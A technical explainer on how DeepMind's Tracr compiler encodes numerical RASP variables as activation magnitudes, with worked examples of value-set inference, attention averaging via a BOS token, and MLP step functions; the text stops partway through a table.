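# How Tracr encodes numerical variables by activation magnitude

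## RASP programs and the transformers Tracr builds from them

Tracr is a compiler that turns short, human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Researchers at Google DeepMind published it in 2023. Users write the programs in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small language for computations on sequences of tokens, which are the words, letters or other symbols that a transformer takes as input. Tracr calculates every weight from the program instead of training the network, so anyone who has the program also knows what each part of the network computes.

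A network compiled by Tracr stores the values of the program's variables in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Tracr encodes each variable in one of two ways. Categorical encoding gives the variable one dimension per possible value. Numerical encoding stores the value as the size of the activation along one dedicated direction, so a count of 3 is an activation of 3.

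### The parts of a transformer

A transformer keeps one vector for each position of its input. With N positions and d numbers per vector, these vectors form an N × d matrix x. Attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), and each layer reads x and adds its output to it instead of replacing it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) follows Elhage and colleagues (2021) in treating x as a "residual stream", a kind of memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. Each layer's output therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it.

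Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of one or more heads, which work independently and whose outputs add up. For every pair of positions i and j, a head computes a score for how strongly position i should look at position j:

s_ij = x_i W_QK x_jᵀ

Here x_i is the vector at the position that looks (the query side), x_j is the vector at the position it may look at (the key side), and W_QK is a matrix of weights. The softmax function then converts the scores of each position i into attention weights:

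a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The weights for each i are positive and sum to 1. Equal scores produce equal weights, and a position whose score is far below the highest gets a weight near 0. The head then multiplies each vector x_j by a second matrix, W_OV, and adds the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij x_j W_OV to the stream at position i. W_QK therefore determines which positions the head reads from, and W_OV determines what it copies from them and which dimensions it writes to. Softmax is the only nonlinear step, so once the attention weights are fixed, a head can only scale numbers and add them together.

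An MLP layer works on each position separately, without access to the rest of the sequence. It computes

MLP(x) = ReLU(x W_1) W_2

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each column of W_1 defines one hidden unit, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and outputs that sum if it is above zero. W_2 then adds the outputs of all hidden units back into the stream with weights of its own. As a function of a single input number, one such unit is flat up to some point and a straight slope beyond it (or the mirror image of this). A sum of many units is a chain of straight segments, and with enough segments it can follow almost any curve.

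### RASP on a five-letter input

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language that serves as a computational model of the transformer. Recurrent neural networks have a natural counterpart in finite automata, but transformers had no comparable model. RASP's operations respect the limits of the transformer architecture. For example, RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

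RASP has two types of variable, sequence operations and selectors. A sequence operation, or s-op, holds one value at every position of the input. On the input "hello", the built-in s-op `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and the built-in s-op `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. A constant is also an s-op, with the same value at every position. A selector is a square table of true and false entries that marks which positions each position attends to.

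A RASP program can make new s-ops by applying a function to existing ones at each position separately, so the function cannot move information between positions. For example, multiplying `indices` by 3 gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12]. A function can also combine several s-ops. A program that keeps the letters at even indices and replaces those at odd indices with dashes turns "hello" into "h-l-o".

For that a program needs `select` and `aggregate`. The operation `select` takes an s-op of keys, an s-op of queries and a comparison, and it fills in the table by comparing every key with every query. `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` lets each position pick out all positions with the same letter as its own, so the row for either "l" in "hello" is true at positions 2 and 3 and false elsewhere. `aggregate` takes a selector and an s-op and, for each position, averages the s-op over the positions that the selector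 picks out. The following program uses both to compute what share of the letters so far are an "l":

```
is_l    = (tokens == "l")
upto    = select(indices, indices, <=)
share_l = aggregate(upto, is_l)
```

The first line produces 1 where the letter is an "l" and 0 elsewhere. For each position, the selector `upto` picks out that position and all earlier ones. At the first "l", position 2, it picks out positions 0, 1 and 2, where `is_l` is 0, 0 and 1, so the average is 1/3.

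Weiss and colleagues treat two cases of `aggregate` specially. If the selector picks a single position, `aggregate` returns that position's value unchanged, so it also works for values that can't be meaningfully averaged, such as letters. For example, if every position of "hello" selects position 1, aggregating `tokens` gives "eeeee". If the selector picks no positions, `aggregate` returns a default value such as 0.

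The last operation, `selector_width`, counts how many positions a selector picks out for each position. It gives the number of times each letter occurs in the word when applied to the same-letter selector, and a running count of positions when applied to `upto`.

| | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `indices` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `is_l` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `share_l` | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
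| width of the same-letter selector | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| width of `upto` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

RASP's position-by-position functions correspond to a transformer's MLP layers, a selector to a pattern of attention weights, and `aggregate` to the weighted sum that a head computes with that pattern. Weiss and colleagues used these correspondences to predict from a program how many layers and heads a transformer would need for a task. To check the predictions, they trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, including reversing, sorting and counting letters. On seven of the eight, the best trained network got more than 99.5% of the test outputs right. This is good evidence that the predicted sizes suffice. However, a network of the predicted size may still solve the task by a different method from the program's, and the sorting networks did as well with one layer fewer.

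Weiss and colleagues did not work out actual weights, which they considered beyond the scope of their paper, but Tracr supplies them. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* that compiling a program proves that a transformer implementing it exists, which writing the program alone does not.

### Why and how Tracr compiles a program

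Tracr is meant for interpretability research, which tries to work out what algorithm a network carries out from its weights and activations. Researchers have many tools for this but few ways to check them. For instance, they train a linear model, called a linear probe, to predict a variable from the activations at one layer, and they treat its accuracy as a measure of how well that layer represents the variable. In an ablation, they remove one component or part of the activations, for example by setting it to zero, and measure how much the network's output changes. If a probe finds a variable in an ordinary language model, researchers can't look up whether the model computes with it, but for a compiled model they can check the program.

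Lindner and colleagues compare the usual situation to designing a microscope lens without pointing it at a known shape. They also suggest using compiled models to isolate a phenomenon for study, or replacing part of a trained network with a compiled part to test whether researchers have understood it. Because compiled models are simpler and tidier than trained ones, they regard a test on them as a minimum bar for a tool, not full validation. They add that some methods might depend on features that only trained models have. If so, even a failure on a compiled model would need careful interpretation.

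Compilation takes six steps. First, Tracr traces the program into a graph that runs from `tokens` and `indices` to the output, with a node for every operation in between. Second, it lists the values each s-op could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite; the list may include values that never occur in practice. Third, it translates each node separately into a piece of network, turning position-by-position functions into MLPs and pairs of `select` and `aggregate` into attention heads, with the selector in W_QK and the aggregation in W_OV. Fourth, it assigns these pieces to layers so that each comes after everything it depends on, using a heuristic that always gives a correct order but sometimes uses more layers than necessary. Fifth, it gives every variable space in the residual stream and stacks the pieces into a complete model. Sixth, it converts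 this model into weight matrices of the right shapes, splitting W_QK and W_OV into the smaller query, key, value and output matrices that transformer code normally uses.

Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft until the final step. In Craft, every dimension of the stream has a label, such as `is_l`. The code repository, DeepMind's *Tracr*, describes the same process in five stages because it combines assigning layers and constructing the model into one stage. The user has to provide a program, a vocabulary and a maximum length. In the repository's example, a program that reverses its input is compiled for the vocabulary 1, 2 and 3, and returns 3, 2, 1 when given 1, 2, 3.

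### What sets a compiled model apart

Every input to a compiled model must start with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. A RASP selector may select no positions, as when a program searches "hello" for the letter "z", but softmax attention weights always sum to 1. If all scores were equally low, softmax would spread the weight evenly over the whole sequence, as if the selector had selected every position. In such cases, the head attends to the BOS position instead. Tracr also uses this position as a reference point for counting, although the RASP program itself has no access to it.

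One dimension of the stream, named `one`, holds the value 1 at every position. The MLP formula above has no constant term, and without a constant a hidden unit could not switch on at a threshold such as 2.5. Tracr gets the constant by multiplying `one` by a weight.

Compiled models have no layer normalisation, an operation in most transformers that rescales the vector at each position to a standard mean and spread. This matters for numerical variables because layer normalisation would make the activation that represents a count of 3 grow or shrink depending on what else the vector contained at that position.

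Tracr gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the subspaces of all other variables. It reserves that subspace through the entire network, including the layers before the program computes the variable and those after its last use. The stream therefore gets wider with every variable in the program, but no variable can interfere with another, and a reader who knows the labels can read each value directly from the activations.

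The main example of Lindner and colleagues, a program named `frac_prevs`, combines these ingredients. It is the program given above for the share of "l", with "x" in place of "l". Its compiled form has a stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: the tokens including BOS, the positions, and `one`. The other two, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, are numerical. The first attention layer does nothing, because the architecture always begins with attention and this program needs an MLP first. On the input "xacx", preceded by BOS, the first MLP writes a 1 into `is_x` at the two positions that contain an "x". The second attention layer averages `is_x` over each position and those before it, and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 into `frac_prevs`. The second MLP does nothing, and the output stage reads the four fractions directly from that dimension.

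## One direction per number, and the list of values behind it

Before Tracr calculates any weights, it must determine how to represent each s-op in the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues limited the compiler to two encodings, categorical and numerical, for simplicity. Other encodings, such as binary digits, would be possible.

### The two encodings

Suppose an s-op s can take k values, v_1 to v_k, and let s(i) be its value at position i.

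Categorical encoding gives s k orthogonal unit vectors, e_1 to e_k. If s(i) = v_m, the stream at position i contains e_m and none of the others. The values in these k dimensions therefore form a one-hot vector, with a 1 in one dimension and 0 in the rest.

In numerical encoding, Tracr assigns the variable s a single unit vector u. The residual stream at position i contains s(i) · u, so the coefficient of u is the value of s at that position.

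No other variable uses these directions, so a dot product is enough to read either encoding. The product x_i · u equals s(i), while x_i · e_m equals 1 if the value is v_m and 0 otherwise. The dimension labels show which encoding a variable has. A categorical variable named `count` has labels with a colon, such as `count:3`, and a numerical one has the single label `count`.

Take a count that runs from 0 to 5, such as the number of times a letter occurs in a word of up to five letters:

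| Count | Categorical (six dimensions) | Numerical (one dimension) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 5 |

The gap widens as the maximum input length grows. For a maximum length of 100, a categorical count needs 101 dimensions, while a numerical count still needs one. (In both cases, Tracr adds one more numerical dimension for an intermediate result of the count.) Categorical encoding needs especially many dimensions when an s-op combines two others. An s-op that pairs each of 26 letters with each of 10 positions needs 260 dimensions, one for each possible value.

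In the categorical encoding, any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart, so counts of 0 and 4 are equally far from 5. This suits letters, which have no natural order or size. On a numerical direction, the distance between two values is their difference. Fractions and negative numbers need no special treatment. For example, a program in Tracr's repository that checks brackets outputs −1/8 at the end of "a()b(c))", because the eight characters include one more closing bracket than opening brackets.

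A numerical variable with the value 0 adds nothing to the residual stream, so the activation alone can't show whether the network has computed a 0 or hasn't computed the variable yet. A categorical variable with the value 0 is instead stored as a 1 in the dimension `count:0`, so if all six dimensions are empty, the variable has no value at that position.

### How the programmer chooses

The original RASP has no notion of encodings, so Tracr extends the language with annotations. In Tracr's Python version of RASP, the programmer wraps an expression in `rasp.numerical` or `rasp.categorical`:

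```
is_l  = rasp.numerical(rasp.tokens == "l")
count = rasp.numerical(rasp.SelectorWidth(same_letter))
```

Here `same_letter` stands for the selector `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`. The annotation changes only how the compiled model represents the result, not what the program computes. Without it, both s-ops would be categorical, and `is_l` would take up two dimensions, one for true and one for false.

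Averages generally require numerical encoding, as Lindner and colleagues explain in the repository's documentation. The average of a 2 and a 4 on a numerical direction is 3, but the average of their one-hot vectors is a half in both `count:2` and `count:4`, which doesn't represent any count. Lindner and colleagues also point out that where both encodings would work, the categorical one generally uses more dimensions and often needs an extra decoding step.

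Categorical encoding is still the default, and it suits most of what a RASP program does. It works for values of any type and allows any function of two s-ops, whereas numerical inputs allow only a weighted sum. Selectors also depend on it, because when queries and keys are one-hot vectors, each entry of W_QK corresponds to one pair of values, so Tracr can write any selector into that matrix.

If queries and keys were encoded numerically, attention could not test even whether they are equal. For a fixed query, the score would be a linear function of the key. Over the keys 0, 1 and 2, such a function is highest at 0 or 2, or the same at all three, so a position with the query 1 could never select only the key 1.

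The inputs `tokens` and `indices` are always categorical, and the compiler rejects a program that annotates either as numerical. Tokens may be letters, which have no magnitude to store. Positions are numbers, but programs mostly use them in selectors, as in `select(indices, indices, <=)`. The model's input stage is also built for one-hot vectors. It looks up one for the token and one for the position and adds them.

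A program that needs the position as a magnitude can obtain it with a Map, Tracr's name for a function applied to one s-op at each position. Annotated as numerical, the Map compiles to an MLP that calculates

0 · x_0 + 1 · x_1 + 2 · x_2 + 3 · x_3 + 4 · x_4

where x_m is the activation of `indices:m`. Only one of these activations is 1, so the sum is the position number. The MLP writes it to a new direction, and the original one-hot vector stays in the stream.

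### How Tracr works out the possible values

Categorical encoding requires Tracr to know all possible values of an s-op in advance, because each needs a dimension. The compiler therefore attaches a value set, a finite list of possible values, to every s-op. The code for this is in the file `basis_inference.py` in Tracr's repository. It goes through the program's graph in an order that guarantees that it reaches each s-op only after the s-ops that feed into it. It skips selectors, which have no values of their own in the stream. For each s-op it applies one of these rules, where n is the maximum input length:

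| S-op | Value set |
|---|---|
| `tokens` | the vocabulary |
| `indices` | 0, 1, …, n − 1 |
| a constant | that constant |
| Map of one s-op | the function's result for each value of the input |
| SequenceMap of two s-ops | the function's result for every pair of input values |
| selector width | 0, 1, …, n |
| categorical aggregate | the same values as the s-op it aggregates |
| numerical aggregate | each value of the s-op it aggregates, divided by each of 1, 2, …, n |

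For a Map, Tracr runs the programmer's Python function on every listed input and collects the results. Adding 1 to tokens from the vocabulary {1, 2, 3} gives {2, 3, 4}. If the function fails on an input with an arithmetic error, Tracr logs a warning and leaves out that result, on the assumption that the input will never occur. For example, taking 1/x over the vocabulary {0, 1, 2} gives {1, 1/2}.

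For a SequenceMap, Tracr tries every combination of values from the two lists, without checking whether both values can occur at the same position. For example, one of the repository's tests starts with the vocabulary {0, 1}, adds 1 to each token to get {1, 2}, and then adds the resulting s-op to itself. The only possible sums are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, but Tracr also tries 1 + 2, so its list is {2, 3, 4}. The model therefore has a dimension for 3 that no input activates.

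The rule for selector width is also the same for every selector, so the list for `upto` starts at 0 even though its width is always at least 1. By contrast, the rule for a categorical aggregate needs no arithmetic, because the aggregate only copies a value from one position to another.

The rule for numerical aggregates is meant for s-ops that contain only 0 and 1, so that the average is a share. Take `share_l` from the "hello" example, compiled for inputs of up to five letters. Dividing both values of `is_l` by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 produces ten quotients, five of which are 0, and leaves six different values:

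{0, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 1}

According to Lindner and colleagues, the only mistake these rules make is to list too many values. But the rule for numerical aggregates can also leave values out, because it only divides 1 by the length and so misses shares with a larger numerator. On the input "hello", the last value of `share_l` is 2/5, which is not on the list. The missing value is harmless if the program only outputs the share, but it can cause errors if an MLP applies a function to the share.

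### Why a numerical variable needs a list

Tracr computes an s-op's value set before it checks the encoding. If the s-op is categorical, Tracr creates one dimension for each value. If it is numerical, Tracr creates one dimension named after the s-op, regardless of how many values there are, but keeps the value set in the graph for the rest of compilation.

The lists can be long. The bracket program above subtracts the share of closing brackets so far from the share of opening brackets so far. With a maximum length of 5, each share can take the six values listed for `share_l`. Tracr computes the difference for all 36 pairs, which gives 27 distinct values. One direction can encode all of them, while a categorical variable would need 27 dimensions.

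The compiled network does not restrict the activation to the listed values. The activation is an ordinary floating-point number, and the attention head that computes a share of 1/3 may produce a very slightly different number. The head can also output 2/5, even if 2/5 is not on the list, because it averages the numbers it attends to without using the list.

MLPs need the value set because the programmer can apply any Python function to a numerical s-op, and the compiler has no formula for that function. The compiler can only run the function on particular inputs and build a network that reproduces the results, so it needs a finite list of inputs, which the value set supplies. According to Lindner and colleagues, the first layer of such an MLP sorts the incoming activation into buckets, and the second layer assigns an output to each bucket. Tracr can place the buckets around the values in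 the set.

Suppose a program squares a count from 0 to 5. Tracr runs the function on each of the six values and obtains 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. In the compiled model, an activation of 2.98 falls into the bucket for 3, and the MLP outputs 9, although 2.98 squared is about 8.88. The list of values thus lets the model correct small errors in the activation, if the true value is on the list.

A weighted sum of two numerical s-ops (LinearSequenceMap) is simple enough to compute without buckets. Its MLP uses only the two weights and works for any pair of inputs, whether or not they appear in the value sets. Tracr still calculates a value set for the result, using the same all-pairs rule, in case a later MLP needs one.

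### Reading the result at the end of the model

The encoding of the program's final s-op determines how the model produces its output. For a categorical s-op, the output stage finds the dimension with the largest activation and returns that dimension's value. If `count:3` holds 0.98 and the other dimensions are close to 0, the result is exactly 3.

For a numerical s-op, the output stage reads the activation along the s-op's direction and returns it unchanged, without rounding it or comparing it with the value set. An activation of 2.99 therefore comes out as 2.99. The repository's tests allow for such deviations by accepting numbers within about 0.5% of the expected result, or 0.015 for a count of 3.

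A programmer who wants exact whole numbers can annotate the final count as categorical instead. The tests compile an input-length program both ways, and for "abc" both versions should give 3 at every position. The categorical version chooses among six dimensions, while the numerical version reads a single activation.

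## Averaging a numerical variable with attention

Tracr compiles an `aggregate` of a numerical s-op into a single attention head. At every position, this head has to average the s-op over the positions that the selector picks out, with equal weight for each, and return 0 if the selector picks out none. The example here is `frac_prevs`, which computes the share of "x" among the letters so far. In Tracr's version of RASP it reads:

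```
is_x       = rasp.numerical(rasp.tokens == "x")
prevs      = rasp.Select(rasp.indices, rasp.indices, rasp.Comparison.LEQ)
frac_prevs = rasp.numerical(rasp.Aggregate(prevs, is_x, default=0))
```

On the input x, a, c, x, the program should return 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

### From selector to attention scores

Tracr first writes the selector's comparison into a matrix, W_sel, with a row for every possible query value and a column for every possible key value. An entry is 1 if the comparison holds for that pair and 0 if it doesn't. For `prevs`, queries and keys are both position numbers. The entry for query 2 and key 1 is 1, because 1 ≤ 2, and the entry for query 1 and key 2 is 0. Queries and keys are one-hot vectors, so the product x_i W_sel x_jᵀ picks out a single entry of the matrix, which is 1 if position i selects position j and 0 otherwise.

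Tracr then makes two changes to this matrix, which Lindner and colleagues describe in an appendix. It adds a term for the BOS position, and it multiplies everything by the inverse temperature, which is 100 by default:

W_QK = 100 · (W_sel + ½ · e_oneᵀ e_bos)

Here e_one is the unit vector of the dimension `one`, and e_bos is the unit vector of the dimension that marks the BOS token. The added term is a matrix whose only nonzero entry is in the row for `one` and the column for BOS.

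Every position has a 1 in `one`, so every position gives the BOS position a score of 100 · ½ = 50. W_sel adds nothing to that score, because the BOS position contains only its own token and `one`. It has no position number, since Tracr starts counting positions at the first letter. The extra term in turn has no effect on the scores of the letters, whose BOS dimension is 0. This leaves only three possible scores: 100 for a selected position, 50 for BOS and 0 for a position that the selector leaves out. For `prevs` on x, a, c, x, the scores are:

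| Looking from | BOS | x (0) | a (1) | c (2) | x (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (0) | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a (1) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| c (2) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| x (3) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

### From scores to equal weights

Suppose that a position selects m of the n letters in the input, and m is at least 1. Softmax gives each selected position the weight

e^100 / (m · e^100 + e^50 + (n − m)) = 1 / (m + e^−50 + (n − m) · e^−100)

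Dividing the numerator and the denominator by e^100 gives the right-hand side. Since e^−50 is about 2 × 10^−22, the weight is 1/m minus roughly e^−50/m². BOS receives about e^−50/m, and each letter outside the selection receives about e^−100/m.

Errors of this size disappear in practice because the finished model calculates with 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. The weight it computes is therefore 1/m, rounded. Rounding causes more error, and how much depends on the hardware. Google's TPU chips multiply matrices with 16-bit precision by default, which leaves about three digits, so the end-to-end tests in Tracr's repository switch them to 32 bits.

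The factor of 100 keeps BOS and the unselected positions out of the average. Without it, the scores would be 1, ½ and 0, and softmax would give substantial weight to positions that the selector leaves out. The first letter of x, a, c, x shows the effect. It selects only itself, so the average of `is_x` should be 1:

| Inverse temperature | Weight on itself | Average of `is_x` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.369 | 0.505 |
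| 10 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 1 − 2 × 10^−22 | 1 to within rounding |

At an inverse temperature of 1, the last letter, which is also an "x", still has a weight of 0.136 in the average. At an inverse temperature of 10, nearly all the remaining error comes from BOS, which has a weight of 0.007 and a value of 0.

The value of ½ for BOS is a compromise between two errors. If its score were 100 · β instead, BOS would take a weight of about e^(−100(1 − β))/m from the selected positions. At a position that selects nothing, each letter would get about e^(−100β), although it should get 0. Raising β makes the first error larger and the second smaller, and at β = ½ both are of the order of e^−50. With β = 0.9, for example, the average of a single 1 would come out as 0.99995. (Tracr does set β to 1 when it counts positions. BOS then gets the same weight as each selected position, so its weight depends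 on how many positions the selector picks out.)

### From weights to an average

The matrix W_OV determines what the head copies. For a numerical aggregate, it has to carry one number from one dimension to another, so a single entry of 1 is enough, in the row for `is_x` and the column for `frac_prevs`:

W_OV = e_is_xᵀ e_frac_prevs

Multiplying the vector at position j by this matrix gives is_x(j) · e_frac_prevs, which is the value of `is_x` at that position, now written along the direction for `frac_prevs`. All other dimensions drop out. The head adds up these vectors with the attention weights, so its output at position i is

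Σ_j a_ij · is_x(j) · e_frac_prevs ≈ (1/m) · Σ_(j selected) is_x(j) · e_frac_prevs

The coefficient of e_frac_prevs is the sum of the selected values divided by m, the number of selected values. This is the mean that RASP defines for `aggregate`, and softmax already does the division, so no separate step is necessary. The dimension `frac_prevs` was 0 before this layer, so the activation equals the mean after the head adds its output. If a layer computes several aggregates at once, each has its own head and its own output direction, so their results don't mix.

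The calculation doesn't depend on `is_x` containing only 0 and 1. A unit test in the repository's `categorical_attn_test.py` builds the same kind of head with a selector that picks every position and applies it to other numbers. The head returns 3 at all five positions for the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and 0 at all three positions for −1, 0 and 1, within the test's tolerance of about one part in ten million. So the attention weights can average any numbers, including negative ones, even though the compiler only allows averages of variables that are 0 or 1.

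The test also runs the head with causal attention, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. A mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of 0. On 1 to 5, the same head now returns the running averages 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Tracr offers causal attention as a compiler option. Lindner and colleagues point out that `frac_prevs` then no longer needs its own selector for earlier positions, since the mask already hides the later ones.

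Users can add special padding tokens to short inputs so that all inputs have the same length. A selector that picks every position would also pick this padding, which would distort the average. The model therefore masks padding tokens in every attention layer, so they affect neither the sum nor the number it is divided by.

### Positions that select nothing

In `frac_prevs`, every position selects at least itself, so the BOS term makes no difference to the result. It matters if the program uses < instead of ≤ and computes the share of "x" among the earlier letters only. The first letter then has nothing to select. Its scores are 50 for BOS and 0 for the n letters, and softmax gives BOS the weight

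e^50 / (e^50 + n) = 1 / (1 + n · e^−50)

For any realistic input length, this is 1 to within rounding. The head therefore reads from BOS alone, where `is_x` is 0, and returns 0. On x, a, c, x, the modified program returns 0, 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Without the BOS term, BOS and the four letters would all score 0 at the first position, so each would get a weight of 1/5. The head would then return 2/5, because two of the letters are "x".

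With a default of 0, the activation is 0 at the first position, which has no earlier letters, and would also be 0 at a later position where none of the earlier letters is an "x". The numerical direction alone can't distinguish the two cases.

The head itself could return a different default. W_OV also has a row for the BOS dimension, and any number in that row becomes the output wherever the head attends to BOS. A second unit test uses a selector that picks nothing and checks six defaults from −3 to 2. But the compiler accepts only a default of 0 for numerical aggregates, so the BOS row is empty.

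All of this depends on the BOS position containing nothing except its own token and `one`, an assumption noted in a code comment. If an earlier layer wrote a 5 there in the dimension that the head averages, every position with an empty selection would receive a 5 instead of the default.

### Why the same average fails for a one-hot variable

Tracr uses the same construction to aggregate a categorical s-op, except that W_OV has one entry of 1 for each possible value, which copies each dimension of the input variable to the matching output dimension. If the selector picks a single position, the output is that position's one-hot vector. Another test in the same file uses this to shift a sequence by one place, turning 1, 4, 3, 2 into 4, 3, 2, 1.

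If the selector picks several positions, the head averages their one-hot vectors. For example, if a program aggregates `tokens` with `prevs` on the input x, a, c, x, the head at the third position attends equally to "x", "a" and "c" and writes 1/3 into each of their dimensions. The resulting vector gives the frequency of each letter so far, but it doesn't represent any one letter.

The error can spread in ways that are hard to predict from the program. If this is the program's final s-op, three letters tie for the largest activation, and the output stage returns one of them. If a later attention head uses the result as a query to select positions with the same letter, a matching position gets a score of 100 · 1/3, or about 33. This is less than the 50 for BOS, so the head behaves as if there were no match.

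Lindner and colleagues therefore state that a head can aggregate categorical values only if it never attends to more than one token. But the head also works if it attends to several positions that all have the same value, since averaging identical one-hot vectors gives the same vector.

### The example layer by layer

For the vocabulary a, b, c and x and a maximum length of 5, Tracr's code assigns the 14 dimensions of the `frac_prevs` model as follows:

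| Dimensions | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c`, `tokens:x` | 4 | the letter, one-hot |
| BOS and padding | 2 | the two special tokens |
| `indices:0` to `indices:4` | 5 | the position, one-hot |
| `one` | 1 | always 1 |
| `is_x` | 1 | 1 for an "x", otherwise 0 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | the share of "x" so far |

The input stage fills the first 12 dimensions. At the letter "a", for example, it writes a 1 into `tokens:a`, `indices:1` and `one`, and the other eleven dimensions of the stream are 0.

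The first attention layer adds nothing. The first MLP then computes `is_x` from the one-hot letter by multiplying each letter's dimension by the result of the comparison for that letter:

0 · tokens:a + 0 · tokens:b + 0 · tokens:c + 1 · tokens:x

One hidden unit is enough for this because the sum is always 0 or 1, and ReLU leaves both values unchanged. At the BOS position all four letter dimensions are 0, so `is_x` is also 0 there, as the next layer requires.

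The second attention layer contains the averaging head. Its scores are those in the table above, and the resulting weights and outputs are:

| Position | Weights on x, a, c, x | `is_x` at this position | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a (1) | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| c (2) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x (3) | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

At the last position, for instance, the head computes 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 + 1/4 · 0 + 1/4 · 1 = 1/2. The BOS position has no position number to use as a query, so its score is 50 for itself and 0 for every letter. It therefore attends to itself, reads a 0 and leaves its `frac_prevs` at 0.

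The second MLP adds nothing either, and the output stage returns the four values of `frac_prevs`.

The second and fourth outputs are equal, although the first two letters contain one "x" and all four contain two. Attention weights sum to 1, so the head returns the same value for one out of two as for two out of four. A program must use `selector_width` to get the number of positions rather than a fraction.

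## MLPs that apply a function to a magnitude

An attention head can average a numerical variable, but it can't square it, take its reciprocal or test whether it is greater than 2. Tracr leaves such functions to the MLP layers. The programmer writes an ordinary Python function and applies it with a Map, for example to the letter count from the "hello" example:

```
squared = rasp.numerical(rasp.Map(lambda c: c ** 2, count))
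```

Tracr uses the function's result for each value in the value set of `count` to build an MLP that computes a step function. Around each of those values, the MLP's output is constant and equal to the function's result for that value.

### A step made of two hidden units

To build a staircase, the MLP needs something that switches from 0 to 1 at a chosen threshold and then stays at 1. A single ReLU unit can't do this, because its output keeps rising once it is positive. Two units with the same slope can, because the difference between them stops growing as soon as both are positive. For an input activation x and a threshold t, the code in `numerical_mlp.py` in Tracr's repository uses these two units:

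a = ReLU(L · (x − t) + 1)

b = ReLU(L · (x − t))

The second layer of the MLP then subtracts b from a. L is a large number, 100 by default. Together the two units form a step pair, which behaves as follows for a threshold of 2.5:

| Input x | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.495 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 51 | 50 | 1 |

Unit a switches on at t − 1/L and unit b at t, so the difference rises from 0 to 1 along a ramp of width 1/L, or 0.01, just below the threshold. It is exactly 0 below the ramp and exactly 1 above it.

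Each unit needs only two weights in W_1, one for the input variable and one for the dimension `one`, which supplies the constant. For the threshold 2.5, unit a has weights of 100 and −249, and unit b has weights of 100 and −250.

### Adding up the jumps

Tracr sorts the value set into v_1 < v_2 < … < v_k and places a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbours:

t_j = (v_j + v_(j+1)) / 2, for j = 1, …, k − 1

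Let s_j(x) be the output of the step pair at t_j. The MLP computes

g(x) = f(v_1) + Σ_j (f(v_(j+1)) − f(v_j)) · s_j(x)

It starts from the function's result for the lowest value and adds one jump for each threshold that x has passed. At x = v_m, the input has passed the first m − 1 thresholds and none of the others, so the sum becomes

f(v_1) + (f(v_2) − f(v_1)) + … + (f(v_m) − f(v_(m−1))) = f(v_m)

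All the intermediate terms cancel, and the result is exactly the function's value at v_m.

The starting value f(v_1) needs its own hidden unit, because the MLP's second layer has no constant term either. This unit copies `one`, so it always outputs 1, and W_2 multiplies it by f(v_1). A list of k values therefore needs 2(k − 1) + 1 = 2k − 1 hidden units. For example, a count from 0 to 5 needs 11 units, and a count from 0 to 100 needs 201.

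### Squaring the numbers from −2 to 3

A unit test in the repository builds this MLP for f(x) = x² and the value set {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3}. The function's results are 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 and 9, which gives five jumps:

| Threshold | Result below | Result above | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 9 | +5 |

In W_2, the constant unit has a weight of 4. Unit a of each step pair has the jump as its weight, and unit b has the same number with the opposite sign. The following table gives all 11 hidden activations for each of the six inputs, with the step pairs written as "a, b":

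| Hidden units | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pair at −1.5 | 0, 0 | 51, 50 | 151, 150 | 251, 250 | 351, 350 | 451, 450 |
| pair at −0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 51, 50 | 151, 150 | 251, 250 | 351, 350 |
| pair at 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 51, 50 | 151, 150 | 251, 250 |
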